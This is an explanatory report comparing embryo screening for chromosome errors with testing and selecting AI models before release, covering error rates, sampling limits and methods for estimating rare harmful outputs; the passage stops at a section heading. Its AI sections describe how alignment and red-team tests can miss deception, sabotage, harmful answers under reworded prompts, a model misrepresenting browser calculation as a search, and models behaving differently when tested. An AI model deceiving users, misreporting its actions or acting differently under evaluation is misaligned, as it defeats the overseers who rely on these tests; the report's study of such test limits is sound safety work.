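# Choosing embryos and AI systems with imperfect tests: false positives, false negatives and the limits of the comparison

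## What is being screened, and the two ways a test can be wrong

Preimplantation genetic testing examines an embryo's DNA before a pregnancy begins. It depends on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilises eggs outside the body and a clinic later places an embryo in the womb. IVF often yields more embryos than a patient can use at once, so someone has to choose among them, and the tests that guide the choice are sometimes wrong. AI companies can make a broadly similar choice by training several versions of a model, testing them for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and releasing one that passes. Clinics have been choosing among tested embryos since around 1990, in very large numbers, and AI developers have no comparable record to draw on.

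### From eggs to a chosen embryo

The process starts with hormones that ripen many eggs in one month instead of the usual single egg. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, laboratory staff add sperm, and the embryos grow in an incubator for five to seven days. By then an embryo that is developing well has become a blastocyst, a hollow ball whose inner cells will form the fetus and whose outer layer, the trophectoderm, will form the placenta.

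Most eggs never become blastocysts, so a clinic usually has only a few embryos to choose from. In *The reproductive potential of vitrified-warmed euploid embryos declines following repeated uterine transfers*, a study of couples who planned genetic testing, doctors collected 13.4 eggs on average. About 75% of the eggs were mature, 76% of those fertilised, and 62% of the fertilised ones became blastocysts. At those rates, thirteen eggs produce four or five blastocysts (the embryologists took cells from 4.1 per couple). Of the 581 couples, 194 had no blastocyst to test.

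The test mainly looks for a wrong number of chromosomes. Human cells normally carry 46, in 23 pairs, and an egg or sperm should carry one from each pair. When chromosomes are sorted incorrectly, the embryo ends up with one too many or too few. Geneticists call such an embryo aneuploid, and one with the normal count euploid. *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination and aneuploidy* (2026) used clinical tests for 24,788 couples. Of 139,419 five-day embryos with usable data, 41,480 (29.8%) had at least one aneuploid chromosome, and most of the errors came from the egg.

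Aneuploidy accounts for most miscarriages, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy* (Bacal, Li and colleagues, 2025). It also causes failed implantation and birth defects. Some aneuploid embryos survive to birth. The most familiar example is Down syndrome, which is caused by an extra chromosome 21. An extra X chromosome may cause no obvious outward signs.

The screen for these errors is preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A, called PGS in older papers). An embryologist uses a laser to open a small hole in the embryo's shell and removes five to ten trophectoderm cells. Most clinics send the cells to an outside laboratory and freeze the embryo while they wait for the result. Laboratories once counted chromosomes with FISH and CGH, but most now sequence the DNA or use a microarray.

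Clinics use the result to rank embryos. According to Bacal and colleagues, they transfer euploid embryos first and usually advise patients to discard aneuploid ones. Mosaic embryos, whose sample seems to contain both normal and abnormal cells, rank in between. *Association between single euploid embryo transfer and pregnancy outcomes* describes one clinic's rules. Its laboratory counted a missing or duplicated stretch of DNA as abnormal if it was at least four million letters long. The clinic transferred only euploid embryos and discarded every fully aneuploid one, while patients decided whether to freeze or discard the mosaics.

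None of this is settled medicine. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), a professional body that issues guidance to fertility doctors in the United States, published *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* in 2024. The paper reports that the share of American IVF cycles with genetic testing rose from 14% in 2014 to 44% in 2019, but it does not recommend PGT-A for all patients because trials have not shown that it helps them all.

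Two other kinds of embryo test also use a biopsy but differ in most other ways. A single-gene test looks for one mutation known to run in the family. In *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Families at Risk of Haemophilia*, embryologists graded the embryos by appearance and transferred the best-looking unaffected one. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic effects to estimate the risk of a condition such as heart disease. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) advises clinics not to offer this kind of test.

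### The AI counterpart

A large language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers then reshape its behaviour with feedback and reward signals, a stage they call post-training. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, post-training generally improves the model but can also teach it the wrong behaviour, such as answering confidently without the relevant knowledge or cheating to win. Developers mostly have to look for these faults by watching what the model does, because they have no equivalent of an embryo's chromosome count.

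A developer can produce several candidates for release by repeating the training with different data or settings, by saving checkpoints (copies of the network at successive moments in one run), or by post-training one network into several variants. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three separate runs to test whether documents about AIs behaving well or badly, added midway through training, affect how a model behaves in other situations. That comparison was for research, but choosing a product to release would have the same structure.

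An alignment test checks whether a model will behave as its developers intend, usually by putting it in a staged situation. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the standard method, which is to give the model a goal, write a scenario in which the user's interests conflict with that goal, leave an opening for the model to misbehave, and score what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three earlier Anthropic models, including a pre-release preview of Opus 4.5, staged research work to see whether they would sabotage it, and found no instances of sabotage. The developer uses results like these to decide whether to release the model, train it further or shelve it.

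*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) proposes the procedure that most closely matches embryo selection. The developer has a list of ideas for training a well-behaved model, picks one at random, and trains a model with it. The developer runs the alignment test only after training. If the model fails, the developer discards it and trains another using a different idea, repeating this until a model passes.

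| Embryo screening | AI development |
|---|---|
| Eggs from one collection | Training runs, checkpoints or variants from one project |
| A blastocyst | A trained model |
| A wrong number of chromosomes | A fault such as a readiness to deceive users |
| A biopsy of five to ten cells | A set of prompts and staged scenarios |
| A reading of euploid, mosaic or aneuploid | A score, with a pass mark |
| Transfer to the womb | Release to users |
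| Freezing for later use | Keeping the saved model in storage |
| Discarding | Shelving or deleting |
| (nothing) | Retraining the same model |
| Pregnancy and birth | Behaviour in actual use |

The table is an analogy between the steps of two decisions, so a finding about embryos is not evidence about AI models, or the reverse. The empty cell marks one difference between them. A clinic that dislikes a test result cannot correct the embryo, whereas a developer will often try to correct the model first.

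### Counting the errors

In this report, a candidate is an embryo or AI model being tested. Each candidate is either sound or defective, regardless of its test result. A sound embryo could become a healthy baby, and a sound model doesn't have the fault the test looks for. The test either flags a candidate as defective or passes it. A flag is a positive result, as in medicine, where a positive means the test found the problem it was looking for. A false positive is a sound candidate that the test flags, and a false negative is a defective candidate that the test passes.

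A test's sensitivity is the share of defective candidates that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound candidates that it passes. The base rate, which doesn't depend on the test, is the share of all candidates that are defective.

A patient who has a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability is called the positive predictive value for a flag and the negative predictive value for a pass. It depends on the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the proportion of embryos that are defective. The easiest way to calculate it is to count embryos. For example, a clinic might test 100 embryos, 40 of them defective, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

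| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Passed | 4 | 54 | 58 |

The test catches 36 of the 40 defective embryos and misses 4. It passes 54 of the 60 sound ones and wrongly flags 6. Of the 42 flags, 36 are right, which is 86%. Of the 58 passes, 54 are right, or 93%. Bayes' rule is the same division with shares in place of counts:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

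With these numbers it gives 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), which is again 86%.

Now keep the test as it is and change only the embryos.

| Defective, out of 100 | Correct flags | False positives | False negatives | Correct passes | Flags that are right | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 50% | 99% |
| 40 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 54 | 86% | 93% |
| 80 | 72 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 97% | 69% |

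When only 10 of the 100 embryos are defective, half of the flags are wrong, because there are 90 sound embryos the test could wrongly flag and only 10 defective ones it could catch. The test itself is no worse. When 80 are defective, a flag is almost certainly right, but nearly a third of the passes are wrong.

Clinics see nearly this whole range, mainly because errors in the egg become more common with age. In one large Chinese trial that ASRM describes, the women averaged 29 years and the test called 17% of the embryos aneuploid. In a smaller trial of women aged 38 to 41, the figure was 79%, though the embryologists tested a single cell from three-day embryos. *Incidence of aneuploidy in embryos studied using PGT-A in Mexico* reports 27% for women under 30 and 62% for women over 40, and the odds rose by about a tenth with each year of age. *Assisted Reproductive Technologies in Latin America*,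 a regional registry, reports 76% for women 40 and over. An "aneuploid" result therefore deserves less trust when the patient is 28 than when she is 42.

Such figures are shares of embryos that a test flagged, and some flags are false, so they can differ from the base rates. In the first row of the table, the test flags 18 embryos although only 10 are defective. If the test in the Chinese trial had 90% sensitivity and specificity, a 17% flag rate would mean that only about 9% of the embryos were defective and that more than half of the flags were wrong. The 90% figures are illustrative, and the test's real error rates may have been lower.

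The middle row is close to published estimates for PGT-A. Bacal and colleagues pooled 40 studies that compared the biopsy with the inner cells or the whole embryo, and found that 89.2% of aneuploid results and 94.2% of euploid results were confirmed. But these studies checked only whether the chromosome results matched, and an embryo with the right number of chromosomes can still fail for another reason. In an American-led trial at 34 clinics, which ASRM also reviews, only half of the transfers after PGT-A led to a pregnancy that continued to 20 weeks. Some of those failures presumably had nothing to do with the embryo, but a pass on PGT-A rules out only one kind of defect. Similarly, a model that passes a test for deception may still have other faults.

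For AI models the base rate is anyone's guess, and some guesses are gloomy. MacDermott supposes that nine out of ten training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one that does not pursue what its developers intend, and that the test is right about 90% of models of either kind. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 sound ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 defective ones. A pass is then worth no more than a coin toss, which is still five times better than releasing a model untested. With only 1% of models sound, and sound models merely twice as likely to pass as defective ones, the chance that a passing model is sound comes to 2%. (All of this assumes that the developer only accepts or rejects finished models and never trains them against the test.)

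MacDermott's post treats each idea as having an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter objected that they expect the chances to be correlated, because either alignment is fairly easy and many of the ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. If it is hard, the whole list might contain no sound idea for a developer to select. Sibling embryos' chances are not fully independent either, since they share their parents' ages and genes, but a couple with one aneuploid embryo often also has a euploid one.

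For AI systems, a test's sensitivity is no better known than the base rate. *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of a model that passes 97% of an evaluation, a result that means something different if the evaluation's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%. Suppose the score is the share of staged situations in which the scorer saw no misconduct, and the scorer never raises a false alarm. Then the model misbehaved in about 3% of the situations if sensitivity is 99%, but in 5% if it is 60%, because the scorer missed two in every five cases of misconduct.

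### When "false positive" means the opposite

Some writing on AI uses these terms in the opposite sense. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) calls an alignment scheme a false positive if researchers believe it will work but it will not, and a false negative if they wrongly reject it. A later post by Worley, *Comparing AI alignment approaches to minimize false positive risk*, ranks several research programmes by "false positive risk" in the same sense.

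Both usages are valid. A positive result is good news in Worley's imagined test, which checks for success, and bad news in a medical screen, which checks for a defect. The difference causes confusion when someone applies advice from one field to the other. Worley argues that researchers should prefer false negatives to false positives, because passing over a good scheme wastes some time while trusting a bad one could be catastrophic. In embryo screening terms, this means accepting more false positives to get fewer false negatives. Sensitivity and specificity also swap, as do the two predictive values. Readers of any such paper can avoid confusion by checking whether the test let a bad candidate through, which is a false negative in the clinical sense, whatever the paper calls it.

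### Moving the cut-off

Few tests give a plain yes or no at the start. The laboratory gets a reading on a scale, such as the apparent share of abnormal cells in the biopsy, and an alignment test gives a score. Somebody then chooses a cut-off, and the choice settles how the errors divide. Here are the same 100 embryos, 40 of them defective, with invented but typical numbers:

| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
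|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at the slightest sign of trouble | 15 | 1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| Flag at a middling reading | 6 | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Flag only when the sign is strong | 1 | 10 | 75% | 98% |
| A better test, middling reading | 3 | 2 | 95% | 95% |

The first three rules use the same test with different cutoffs. Sound and defective embryos overlap in their readings, so any cutoff in the overlap misclassifies some of each, and moving it to pass more sound embryos also passes more defective ones. A clinic that flagged every embryo would never transfer a defective one, but none of its patients would have a baby. The middle rule makes the fewest errors in total, but it is the best only if the two kinds of error are about equally bad.

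The last row is a different sort of change, because both errors fall together. In a laboratory, this takes a test whose readings for sound and defective embryos overlap less. Worley likewise says that researchers can trade one error for the other at will, by trying more or fewer of the ideas they think unlikely to work. Worley thinks they have less control over lowering the overall error rate, because it depends on how often individual researchers are wrong.

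## How a few cells or a few prompts stand in for the whole

Embryo laboratories have changed their main chromosome test several times since the 1990s, mostly to read more chromosomes from the same tiny sample. But a clinic still has to judge a whole embryo from a handful of cells. An AI developer similarly has to judge a model from its answers to a limited number of prompts.

### Counting coloured dots

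The first widely used test was fluorescence in situ hybridisation (FISH). An embryologist took one of the roughly eight cells in a three-day-old embryo and fixed its nucleus to a glass slide. A technician added probes, short pieces of DNA that carry a fluorescent dye and bind to a matching stretch of one chromosome. Under a microscope, each copy of that chromosome appeared as a coloured dot. Two dots were normal, one suggested a missing chromosome, and three suggested an extra one.

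Only five dyes were available, and dots overlap if there are too many in one nucleus, so laboratories counted only five to nine kinds of chromosome. An embryo whose only fault lay on some other chromosome passed the test. Sermon (2017), in *Preimplantation Genetic Screening*, suggests this as one reason screening with FISH failed to raise pregnancy rates. The test could also miss a fault on a chromosome that had a probe, because the probe marks only one stretch of it. Wilton, Thornhill and colleagues (2009), in *The causes of misdiagnosis and adverse outcomes in PGD*, describe a mother whose chromosomes 11 and 22 had exchanged pieces. The two probes the laboratory used could not reveal the imbalance that the fetus turned out to have.

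The dots are also easy to misread. Two copies of a chromosome can lie on top of each other and look like one dot, and a single copy can split and look like two. A red dot over a green one looks yellow, which some laboratories used as a separate colour. Specks of dirt can glow like dots. Washing the slide too harshly removes faint signals, and washing it too gently leaves probes stuck to the wrong chromosomes. Laboratories often applied a second set of probes to the same nucleus to count more chromosomes, but the DNA degrades with each round and dots from the first round can persist into the next. Several of these faults can cause either kind of error. For example, overlapping dots can make a normal pair look like a missing chromosome, which is a false positive, or make three copies look like a normal pair, which is a false negative.

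According to Wilton and colleagues, commercial probes usually work on 95% to 99% of normal cells. A test that uses nine probes is less reliable, because all nine must work at once. If a laboratory reads each chromosome correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads all nine correctly in 0.98⁹ ≈ 83% of normal cells, and the other 17% look abnormal. The share of normal cells that look abnormal falls to 9% with 99% accuracy per chromosome and rises to 37% with 95%.

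Counting more chromosomes catches more defective embryos, but it also creates more chances to be wrong about a sound one. A test of all 23 pairs that was right 98% of the time on each would flag 37% of normal cells. To flag only 5%, it would have to be right about 99.8% of the time on each pair. An AI developer who rejects any model that fails one of many tests has the same problem. If 20 independent tests each wrongly flag 2% of sound models, together they flag a third of them. (Alignment tests often share a scorer or a style of scenario, so their errors probably overlap and the real total would be lower.)

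### Measuring every chromosome at once

Comparative genomic hybridisation (CGH) covers all the chromosomes. One cell holds too little DNA for it, so the laboratory first copies the DNA many times over (whole-genome amplification). The technician labels the embryo's DNA with one dye and normal DNA with another, mixes them, and lets them bind to a spread of normal chromosomes. Too much of the embryo's colour on a chromosome means the embryo has an extra copy, and too little means a copy is missing. The original version took several days, so clinics had to freeze three-day embryos while they waited. Array CGH makes the same comparison on a chip covered with known fragments of DNA, which is quicker and made the method accessible to most screening centres.

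Laboratories later adopted sequencing, around the time they moved from single cells to trophectoderm biopsies. After amplification, a machine reads a scattering of short fragments totaling less than 0.1% of the genome. Software identifies which chromosome each fragment came from, corrects for uneven copying, and compares each chromosome's count with the count expected from a normal embryo.

Array CGH and this kind of sequencing both measure relative amounts of DNA, so they can miss any fault that leaves the proportions unchanged. An embryo with three of every chromosome has the same proportions as one with two of each. An embryo in which two chromosomes have swapped pieces, with nothing lost or gained, also looks normal. Array CGH can't show which parent a chromosome came from, as Sermon points out, so it misses an embryo with two copies from one parent and none from the other. Another type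 of chip, the SNP array, tracks single-letter differences in the parents' DNA and can detect this.

Mixing the cells together further limits what a biopsy can show. If one of five cells has an extra chromosome 16, the laboratory gets only an average of 2.2 copies and can't tell which cell was responsible. Uneven amplification might produce a similar reading from five normal cells. Abnormalities can also cancel out. If one cell has three copies of a chromosome and another has only one, the average is two, and the biopsy looks normal.

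According to Sermon, sequencing can't distinguish a biopsy with fewer than about 20% abnormal cells from a normal one, or a biopsy with more than about 80% from an entirely abnormal one. Array CGH is coarser. By one estimate Sermon cites, array CGH detects a mixture of normal and abnormal cells in 5% of blastocysts, compared with 29% for sequencing.

### Contamination, copying errors and mix-ups

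Some errors happen before anyone reads a result. Wilton and colleagues reviewed the 24 misdiagnoses and other bad outcomes that clinics had reported to a European registry from 15,158 treatment cycles. Twelve followed the 12,620 cycles that used FISH (0.1%), and twelve followed the 2,538 cycles that used the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR (0.5%). PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and laboratories used it mainly to test for single-gene diseases.

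The true rates must be higher, because a misdiagnosed embryo that never implants goes undetected and some centres may prefer not to publish their mistakes. The registry also could not count sound embryos that clinics discarded by mistake, because nobody can observe how they would have developed. Wilton and colleagues write that the true level "may remain a mystery", and give the usual estimates as under 1% for PCR and under 5% for FISH.

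With PCR, a common cause of wrong results is allele dropout, in which the reaction copies only one of the cell's two versions of a gene. If one faulty version is enough to cause the disease and the reaction misses it, an affected embryo looks healthy. Contamination is the other main risk. Cells from around the egg can cling to the embryo, stray sperm can stick to its shell, and technicians can leave their own DNA in the tube. If a laboratory accidentally tests one of the mother's cells, the result may be clear but describe her genes instead of the embryo's.

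Other errors had nothing to do with the chemistry. One centre thought switched tubes had caused a missed case of beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. Some couples have unprotected sex during treatment, which can lead to a pregnancy from an untested embryo.

In two cases involving Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, a nerve disorder, the laboratory used a single genetic marker to track the faulty gene through the family and got the pattern of inheritance wrong, so it systematically selected affected embryos. Some laboratories test two cells from each embryo as a safeguard, but here testing a second cell would have produced the same wrong result. A bigger sample reduces errors that vary by chance from cell to cell, but not a mistake that repeats every time. Likewise, if a scorer mistakes a certain kind of deception for honesty, an AI developer can't correct it by running more prompts.

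### Embryos with more than one kind of cell

Even if the laboratory reads the biopsy perfectly, the biopsy may not match the rest of the embryo. When the egg or sperm has the wrong number of chromosomes, every cell normally inherits the error, so testing one cell is as informative as testing a hundred. Other errors happen after fertilisation, when one of the embryo's cells divides its chromosomes unequally. That cell's descendants are abnormal and the rest of the embryo is normal, which makes the embryo mosaic. If this happens in one cell of a four-cell embryo, and all the cells then multiply at the same rate, about a quarter of the embryo ends up abnormal. A later error affects a smaller share.

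Errors of both kinds are common. Sermon cites a series of 1,290 trophectoderm biopsies in which 25% had errors only from the egg or sperm, 27% had errors only from later cell divisions, 6% had both, and 42% were normal.

The share of embryos found to be mosaic depends heavily on the test. Array CGH gives 5% and sequencing 29%, while *Current research status and clinical applications of noninvasive preimplantation genetic testing* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports 80% or more with single-cell sequencing. Much of the gap probably comes from embryos with only a few abnormal cells, which a laboratory can find only by examining cells one at a time. If so, the label "mosaic" includes embryos ranging from nearly normal to nearly hopeless.

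Mosaicism also helps explain why a single cell from a three-day embryo was such a poor guide. In one study that Sermon describes, researchers retested 50 embryos that had tested aneuploid by FISH on day three and later became blastocysts. Twenty-nine (58%) had normal chromosomes. The technician might have misread the dots, the sampled cell might have been abnormal in a mostly normal embryo, or the abnormal cells might have died out as the embryo grew. Embryos with severe errors were less likely to survive long enough to be in the study, so 58% is not the false-positive rate among all the embryos flagged by FISH.

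A blastocyst biopsy takes cells from the layer that forms the placenta, but the clinic wants to know about the inner cells that form the fetus. Once the two layers have separated, a new error in one has no effect on the chromosomes of the other. Yang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that abnormal cells end up in the outer layer more often than in the inner one. Of 60,347 placental samples taken during pregnancy, 1,317 were mosaic, and the fetus was also mosaic in only 13% of those cases. These were established pregnancies, so the figure leaves out embryos that failed to implant or miscarried early. The two layers nearly always agree, though, when the embryo is aneuploid throughout.

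Suppose 30% of a mosaic embryo's cells are abnormal and an embryologist draws five cells at random. Each cell has a 70% chance of being normal, so the chance that all five are normal and the test misses the mosaicism is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Abnormal cells in the embryo | Chance that one sampled cell is normal | Chance that five are all normal | Chance that ten are all normal |
|---|---|---|---|
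| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Even when a biopsy picks up abnormal cells, it can give a very inaccurate estimate of their share. If 30% of an embryo's cells are abnormal, a random sample of five contains one abnormal cell 36% of the time, two 31% of the time, and three or more 16% of the time. Two identical embryos could therefore get readings of 0% and 60%.

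Real biopsies do not sample cells at random. The embryologist usually makes the hole opposite the inner cells and sucks out a small clump of neighbouring cells. If the abnormal 30% were scattered evenly through the embryo, the table would be about right. If they formed one solid patch, five neighbouring cells would usually all lie inside it or all outside it, and would give little more information than a single cell. The chance of missing the problem would then rise from 17% towards 70%. However many cells are taken from the outer layer, they also cannot rule out an error confined to the inner cells.

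In a small study that Sermon reviews, researchers took new samples from 15 embryos that had tested as mosaic. The inner cells were normal in 8 of the 15, and 30 of 59 further samples from the outer layer were normal. So a biopsy from a slightly different spot would often have changed the result. Taking more cells would make the test more reliable, but the embryo needs those cells, and taking two from a three-day embryo does more harm than taking one.

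### From cells to prompts

Prompts don't use up a model in this way, so a developer can run as many as time and money allow. But the developer is usually looking for something much rarer. No company would release a model that misbehaved in 30% of conversations. Even a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts is serious for a model that answers a billion prompts a day, because it would happen about 100,000 times daily.

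The arithmetic for prompts is the same as for cells. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 1,000 prompts produce no failures is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 prompts show no failure | Chance that 10,000 show none | Chance that 100,000 show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
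| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A developer who has seen no failures doesn't know the failure rate, of course, but can ask how high it could plausibly be. The usual approach is to find the rate p at which a clean run of n prompts would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to p = 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 prompts with no failures, that upper limit is about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

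Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983, to AI safety tests. If a model answers none of the 520 harmful requests in the public AdvBench set harmfully, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. Kaur argues that such a result is strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model fails in 1% of cases or in 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers it only from 50% to 44%.

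The rule of three depends on strong assumptions, including that the scorer catches every failure and that the tests are independent. Any failures the scorer misses push the real limit above 3/n. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that independence fails when a model works through a long task, because each step depends on earlier ones. A thousand steps in one long task therefore can't be counted as a thousand independent tests.

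The hardest assumption to meet is that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send. (The model must also behave the same way under test as in use, which it may not.) A set of prompts can miss failures much as a biopsy from one spot can miss abnormal cells elsewhere, because failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems, with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b happened when a certain fraction was 2/7. In examples from the other two models, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. A test set for the juggling problem that left out 2/7 would have missed most of gpt-oss-20b's failures, however many other versions it included.

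Small changes in wording can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without any tricks to get round the safety training. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which had essentially the same meaning, it was 19%.

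### Forecasting failures that the test never showed

Counting failures wastes information, because a prompt that almost never produces a harmful answer gets the same zero as one that does so fairly often. A model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Most of those harmful answers were very rare, but checking only the most likely answer had missed nearly all of them.

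*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. The paper estimates the chance p that each test prompt will produce the bad behaviour, then converts it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The paper fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher scores.

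For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could therefore estimate the risk before seeing any harmful answers.

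In the main experiments, researchers asked Claude 3 and 3.5 models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous mistake in safety testing, and a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time.

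The forecast is much better than a bare zero, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The forecast also relies on just ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can shift it. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. They drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same pool, so they did not test what happens when users behave differently from testers.

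Another approach, called importance sampling, deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for it. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect those answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times more often than the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a commercial model rarely have. Kim and colleagues apply a similar method to the inputs, learning which numbers cause failures and testing those more often. Their method needed up to 156 times fewer runs, and the savings grew as failures became more concentrated.

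In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model shows rare behaviour, using only its answers. They start with a batch of prompts, keep the share that produces the worst answers, search for similar prompts that produce even worse ones, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce wastefully long answers. A program builds the prompts from random combinations of word fragments, and the estimates change substantially depending on how it combines them. The results can help compare models under identical conditions, but they don't predict how often a user will run into the problem.

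All these estimates become harder to check as failures become rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computing to be practical. It proposes a new way to score such estimates, because on an ordinary scale one in 10,000 and one in a million are both practically zero, even though the first means a hundred times as many failures.

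For failures that are merely uncommon, a developer can try to make the test more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off before the model's reply, and had an unreleased model write the reply instead. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the simulation's forecast. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

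The method was most useful when the rate of a misbehaviour had changed. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the cases where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. Overall, though, its forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates were no better than assuming that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

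The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfectly faithful setup. The average error also rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when they replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

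Even with realistic prompts, the sample size limits how rare a failure a test can detect. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, as the other rare-event methods do. That would still miss a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, if nothing in the old conversations gives the new model a reason to use it.

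## Finding out how often a test is wrong

A clinic that discards an embryo never learns whether it would have become a baby, so false positives go almost unnoticed in ordinary practice. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 embryos are defective. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity passes 54 sound embryos and 4 defective ones, and wrongly flags 6. A much stricter test might pass 27 sound embryos and 2 defective ones, and wrongly flag 33. With either test, 93% of the embryos available for transfer are sound, so the clinic sees about the same success rate per transfer. The stricter test leaves half as many embryos to transfer, but the doctors could easily attribute that to the patients' age or bad luck.

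When an aneuploid embryo passes the test and implants, doctors may discover the false negative from a miscarriage, a prenatal test or the baby's condition after birth. If the embryo never implants, there is nothing left to examine, and the failure doesn't show that the test was wrong, because many sound embryos also fail to implant.

To measure how often an embryo test is wrong, researchers have tested cells whose chromosomes they already knew, dissected donated embryos, followed pregnancies, and transferred embryos without looking at the test result. Each method compares the test with a different reference standard, meaning whatever the researchers treat as the truth.

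| Reference standard | Question it answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of known type | Can the laboratory read a clean sample correctly? | Whether a biopsy matches its embryo |
| The dissected embryo | Does the biopsy match the other cells? | Whether the embryo would have become a baby |
| Pregnancies after a pass | How often does an aneuploid pregnancy follow a pass? | Embryos that never implanted, and all the discarded ones |
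| Births after transfers that ignored the result | Can a flagged embryo become a baby? | Why a particular embryo failed |

### Known cells, dissected embryos and pregnancies

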